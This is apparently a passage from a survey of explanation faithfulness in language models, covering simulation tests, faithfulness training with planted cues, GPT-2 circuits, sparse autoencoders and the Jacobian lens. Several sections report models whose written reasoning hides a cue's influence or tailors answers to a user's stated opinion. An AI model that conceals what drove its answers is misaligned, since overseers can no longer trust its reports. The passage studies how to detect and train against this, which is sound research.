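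In a later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared self-explanations with feature attributions. They gave three small language models 1,204 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage of text. They used a fixed template to turn the attributions into statements, such as that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence of the passage. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to the second question, with and without an explanation of its answer to the first. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

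| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| After-the-fact explanation | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution in more fluent words | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

In these results, fluency alone did little to make an explanation useful. Attributions that a language model had rewritten to read better were far less useful than the stiff template containing a whole sentence. The choice of unit also matters, as it does in LIME. An isolated word gave the predictor almost no useful information.

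Reasoning before the answer seems much better than an explanation afterwards, but the two studies by Hong and Roth had conflicting results. In the first, explanations given afterwards helped the language-model judges slightly more. The second used two questions about one passage, so a chain of thought could contain facts relevant to both. For instance, one chain of thought included the fact that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, from which the predictor could infer that the model would decline to say when that office was founded.

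Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict another's answers, to separate information about the passage from information about the model. Llama's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, so about three-quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama. This agrees with the comparison by Mayne and colleagues, in which outside explanations did nearly as well as a model's own.

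### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

If self-explanations leave out the causes of an answer, developers could train models to include them, but asking models to do so isn't enough. Hase and Potts told a large Qwen model to reason exhaustively, gave it a definition of faithfulness, and described the test they would use. Describing the test worked fairly well, but training worked far better.

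Counterfactual simulation training rewards a model for reasoning that lets another model predict the first model's answer to a changed version of the question. If the question contains a planted cue, the changed version leaves it out. When the reasoning fails this test, the model rewrites it to state that the cue influenced the answer, and the researchers keep the rewrite only if it leads to a correct prediction. The model then trains on the good examples and learns to avoid the bad ones. The training penalises reasoning that hides a cue's influence or wrongly claims it, but doesn't penalise the model for following a cue, such as a professor's opinion.

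Hase and Potts score the result with

G-mean = √(recall × specificity),

where recall is the share of influential cues that a reader of the reasoning detects, and specificity is the share of harmless cues that the reader correctly ignores. A model that never mentioned any cue would score zero, and so would one that blamed every answer on the cue.

Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On the sentence-pair task, the share of influential cues that the reader detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed that it was a minor matter. After training, the model wrote in its reasoning that the act was inconsiderate and that it would adjust the response to match the user's view, then gave the same answer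 as before.

Better prediction on pairs of questions that differ only in a cue is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a gain on natural pairs of cases, because a correct prediction depends on recognising a real cause. But the evidence is narrow. When Hase and Potts used varied questions on related subjects instead of cues, training improved prediction by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from changes in the model's answers rather than its reasoning. Training on one kind of question didn't improve results on the other.

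The training also carried over poorly to cues that argue against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. For a large Qwen model, the score on these cues rose from 53% to 57%, while the score on cues in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. Hase and Potts connect this with language models' difficulty with negation.

Karvonen and colleagues tried training models on the thousands of investigations that CHIVE had produced, which were more varied. In one version, they showed a model its own conversation and an edit to the prompt, and trained it to answer yes or no to whether the edit would change its behaviour. The trained models did well on new conversations and on planted cues, which weren't part of the training. They roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the same edits as an outsider.

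A correct yes or no helps only someone who already suspects the cause and can't make the edit and rerun the model. In the other version, Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained models to give full explanations, which could reveal a cause nobody had thought of. These explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the specific effects they confidently described were often wrong.

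The tests with planted cues show one way this can go wrong. After training, the smaller Qwen model attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had changed the verdict, but also in 82% of the cases where it had made no difference. The model had learned to mention the cue but not to recognize when it mattered. The larger model distinguished the two kinds of case better, at 61% and 31%. An evaluation that counted only how often explanations mentioned an influential cue would have rated the smaller model higher.

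These scores may understate what the models learned. The models were trained on long conversations with several possible causes, but the test questions were short and had one obvious cause, the planted cue. On investigations with a single clear trigger, the trained models did name it more often, but the same automated procedure had produced both the training material and the test.

Training a model to explain its own behaviour also changes the model. The training examples describe what the original model did, so if its behaviour shifts during training, the explanations may be true of the original model but not of the trained one. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's ordinary responses almost unchanged while it learned to predict the effects of edits, but this did not make the predictions more accurate. A developer could still use the penalty to add such training to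 a finished model with little change to the behaviour that users rely on.

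## Explanations drawn from a network's internal workings

If a faithful explanation must match the process that produces a model's output, comparing outputs can't establish faithfulness, and a language model's own account may leave out what decided the answer. Some researchers therefore dropped LIME's rule of treating the model as a black box and began to study the numbers inside it. Anyone with a copy of a network can record all of these numbers and change any of them while the network runs.

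The difficulty is then to make the explanation intelligible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that any part of a network is trivially a faithful interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. Researchers have to decide which parts to report and how to describe them.

### A circuit that picks the right name

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers claim is responsible for a particular behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for one in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model rates "Mary" as a more likely next word than "John". It prefers the right name in 99.3% of such sentences.

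Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads, the components that carry information from one word's position to another's. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and the circuit uses 26 of them. According to their account, the circuit carries out three steps:

1. Find the names in the sentence.
2. Discard any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, others steer later heads away from "John", and those later heads copy "Mary" to the output.

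To find out whether a part matters, researchers ablate it, or switch it off. Other parts may depend on its usual output, so instead of setting that output to zero, Wang and colleagues replaced it with its average over sentences that contain three different names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next.

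They measured performance by F, the average difference between the scores for the right name and the wrong one. For the whole model M, F is 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. For the circuit C, they calculated F with all the other heads ablated. They then set three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit alone does the task about as well as the model. The gap was 0.46, which means the circuit achieved 87% of the model's score.
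- Completeness: |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of the circuit's parts. If researchers remove the same parts from both, the circuit and the model should still perform alike. The gap was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but a search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09.
- Minimality: for every part *v*, there should be a set K of other parts for which |F(C without K and *v*) − F(C without K)| is large. This shows that *v* contributes something, even if another part normally hides its effect. Every head passed, although some changed the score by only about 1% of F(M).

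Their faithfulness criterion compares only outputs, so it is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness.

A circuit can reproduce all of a model's outputs and still fail to predict what the model does when one of its internal nodes is changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A model copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, and outputs 1 if either node holds a 1. Each node alone reproduces every output, so each counts as a faithful circuit, and preferring smaller circuits doesn't help to choose between them because they are the same size. But if the input is 1 and someone sets the first node to 0, the model still outputs 1, while a circuit consisting of only that node outputs 0.

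GPT-2 has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the heads that normally copy the name, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A simpler circuit without these backup heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, but tests that removed heads at random showed that the simpler circuit was much less complete.

Minimality partly stands in for intelligibility. The whole network would score perfectly on faithfulness and completeness, and only minimality rules it out as an explanation. Minimality therefore has a similar role to Ω in LIME's formula. But it doesn't measure whether anyone understands the result, since a circuit of 10,000 parts would be minimal if each part made a difference. The three-step description makes this circuit readable, but none of the three criteria tests that description, so the scores would be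 the same if Wang and colleagues had misdescribed what every head does.

They tested the descriptions separately. For example, they replaced the outputs of the heads that detect repetition with outputs from sentences where the repeated name first appeared in a different place. This had nearly as large an effect as altering the steering heads directly. Using a different name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. The repetition-detecting heads therefore pass on where the repeated name is, with little information about which name it is.

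The description also predicts a mistake. If the model works by discarding repeated names, it should choose the wrong name more often when both are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the model gave the wrong name the higher probability in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the share was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without finding the circuit, but the result shows that people can use the explanation to predict the model's behavior in new cases.

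The account is still partial. GPT-2 also has layers called MLPs, which sit between its layers of attention heads and process each position separately. The model couldn't do the task when Wang and colleagues ablated all the MLPs after the first, but they otherwise left the MLPs running throughout. Partial accounts are common; according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

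### Scores that depend on the ablation

The 87% figure depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit using other reasonable procedures. Ablating individual connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. Replacing an output with its value from one other sentence gave lower scores than replacing it with an average. Some procedures gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The procedure that best matched the original hypothesis gave a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit usually separated the two names more strongly than the full model did.

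Even the order of the arithmetic affects the result. Suppose the model's score differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the differences first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. In the real data, Miller and colleagues found single sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model fairly well on average, but not on many individual sentences.

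They also argue that the correct circuit for a set of sentences depends on the choice of ablation. Their evidence comes from tiny networks compiled from known programs. One of these networks computes the share of characters so far that are "x". It has a connection that carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. This connection counts as part of the circuit if the ablation sets its signal to zero, which destroys the signal, but not if the ablation replaces the signal with its value from another input, which changes nothing.

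Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on such networks. The methods replace activations with those from other inputs, but researchers had judged them against the circuit found by setting activations to zero. When Miller and colleagues instead judged them against the circuit found by replacement, and adapted two of them to work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

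The choice of ablation therefore partly determines what is being explained. With zeroing, the explanation has to cover why GPT-2 outputs a name at all, as well as why it outputs "Mary". Averaging takes it as given that a name comes next, which leaves only why the name is "Mary" and not "John". A circuit's faithfulness score needs to be reported with the ablation used, just as a LIME weight needs to be reported with its neighbourhood.

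*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that researchers can also get a substantially different circuit by replacing the examples that define a behaviour with equivalent or paraphrased ones.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

In a very small network, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network that had two hidden layers of three neurons. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program could compute this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

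They found 85 circuits that gave every answer correctly. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logical steps in an average of 536 ways consistent with the neurons' activity. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for neurons that could implement each step. For this search they used a stricter causal test, in which they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that both gave the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the neurons.

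Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest reading didn't narrow them to one either. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of readings, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ. They selected the 85 circuits only for matching the outputs, so a test of completeness would probably eliminate some. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss because both passed the causal test.

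Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, report something similar for GPT-2 and the task with the names. They searched for a set of connections that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same ones. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet with either set alone the model ranked the right name higher every time. They conclude that several mechanisms for one task coexist when the model runs normally, and that a circuit is one valid version among many.

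This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The second search resembles the way Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversarial models to reach the same predictions with different attention weights. With about 32,500 connections to choose from, a search may find a set that works in isolation but doesn't play the same role in the intact model. When Chen and colleagues removed the first set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing. Yet the remaining network contained all but 96 of the second set's connections. Either the second set needs those 96, or it works alone but not alongside the rest of the network.

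Other evidence suggests that real models do use parallel mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on Llama-2 7B, a larger language model, in which several pathways produced the answer at the same time. A complete explanation would then include all the pathways, which aren't rival explanations. Different-looking circuits may also carry out the same computation, in which case they don't really conflict. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) discusses a finding of this kind, but the circuits it obtained by varying seven choices in the analysis were not functionally interchangeable.

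Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the model's behaviour. Whether it is acceptable depends on what people want to do. A faithfulness test supports the claim that a circuit's parts are enough to do the task, but not that the model uses only those parts to do it. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour by editing one circuit needs to know whether another pathway would take over.

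### Features, labels and replacement models

A circuit is hard to read if its parts have no clear meaning, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns, called features. A common version minimises

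‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*a*ᵢ|,

where *h* is the original list of activations, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, and *a*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is active. The second term penalises active features in the same way as Lasso penalises weights.

The features don't come with names, and there are far too many for people to label by hand. In 2023, OpenAI introduced an automatic procedure for labeling neurons, and researchers later applied it to features. One language model reads passages in which the neuron is active and writes a label. Another model, given only the label, predicts how active the neuron will be on each word of other passages. The label's score depends on how well these predictions correlate with the neuron's real activity.

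Simulation tests can score labels for a network's features as well as whole explanations. A language model predicts a feature's activations from its label, and the label's score reflects how accurate the predictions are. Suppose a feature in a model that rates reviews gets the label "negation" and a high score. The label then predicts when the feature is active, but the score doesn't show that the model uses the feature to reverse the meaning of "bad" in "not bad". A researcher has to change the feature's activity and see whether the rating changes to find that out. The score also depends on how well the language model can use the label, and a person might predict the activations less accurately.

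In 2025, Anthropic combined features into attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model reaches a particular output. Its researchers first built a replacement model by substituting features for the MLPs. For each prompt, they copied the original model's attention patterns and added corrections wherever the replacement's activations differed from the original's. The corrected replacement exactly reproduces the original's output, and the graph shows how much each feature contributed to later ones.

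The graph leaves part of the computation unexplained. It shows the corrections as error nodes, but not what they represent or what produced them. It also can't explain why the attention heads focused on certain words, because the researchers copied those patterns. The exact match in output is not evidence of faithfulness, because the corrections guarantee it however poor the features are.

Like LIME's surrogate, the replacement model substitutes something simpler for the original, treats the contributions in a single case as adding up, and leaves out small contributions to keep the result readable. But LIME fits its surrogate only to outputs, whereas the replacement model has to reproduce activations inside the network, so a good fit before the corrections is some evidence about the original model's steps. People also choose the components LIME uses, while the replacement model learns its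 features in training. LIME can't show that a photograph's sepia tone mattered unless someone has added colour to its list of components, but a replacement model could learn a feature for sepia that would then need only a label. Either surrogate may still work differently from the original, so researchers check a graph by changing features in the original model and seeing whether the predicted effects follow.

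### Representations that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid the labelling step by describing activations in the model's own vocabulary. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer they compute

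J = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*,

where *h* is the list of activations at one position in that layer and *h*_final is the list in the last layer, at the same position or a later one. They average over positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying *h* by J, then converting the result to word scores as the model itself does in its last layer, gives a ranked list of words.

The lens replaces all the remaining layers with a single linear calculation, so it is a surrogate too. LIME fits a new linear model to each case, while the lens uses the same J for every text.

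In one example, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the "spider" component of the activations for the "ant" component and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

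They also tested whether the part of the activations that the lens can read matters more than the rest. For each intermediate concept, they built a representation without the lens by averaging the activations from prompts that implied the concept. They split this into a part the lens could express in a few words and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they prevented the readable part from changing as a result.

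This is strong evidence that the words name real causes of the answer, but a word in the lens isn't always a cause. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during both tasks, but only the answer about the author depended on it.

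Some computations may also not show up in the lens's output. The model could continue a text with line breaks in roughly the right column, which requires some record of line length, but no numbers appeared in the output. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer.

They next removed the ten most active lens components at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step to nearly zero, but it hardly affected multiple-choice exams or judgements of whether a text was positive. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold results that the model would otherwise have to carry in its activations.

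In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, which is a word or piece of a word. In a test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The readable part never accounted for more than 10% of the overall variance in the model's activations, so the word lists leave out most of what the network represents.

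Other researchers have begun to assess the work. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects comments from invited experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the model of the brain that inspired much of the work. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens finds something significant, but warns that such results are easy to overinterpret after the fact. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the lens mathematically to the best possible linear readout and describes how nonlinear behaviour makes the two differ.

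*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses the lens to look for unfaithful reasoning. It divides each chain of thought into five stages and tracks selected words at each layer. This might reveal a cue that the written reasoning leaves out, such as a professor's opinion. But as with "Spanish", the cue could appear in the lens without affecting the answer, so a researcher would still need to remove it and check whether the answer changed.
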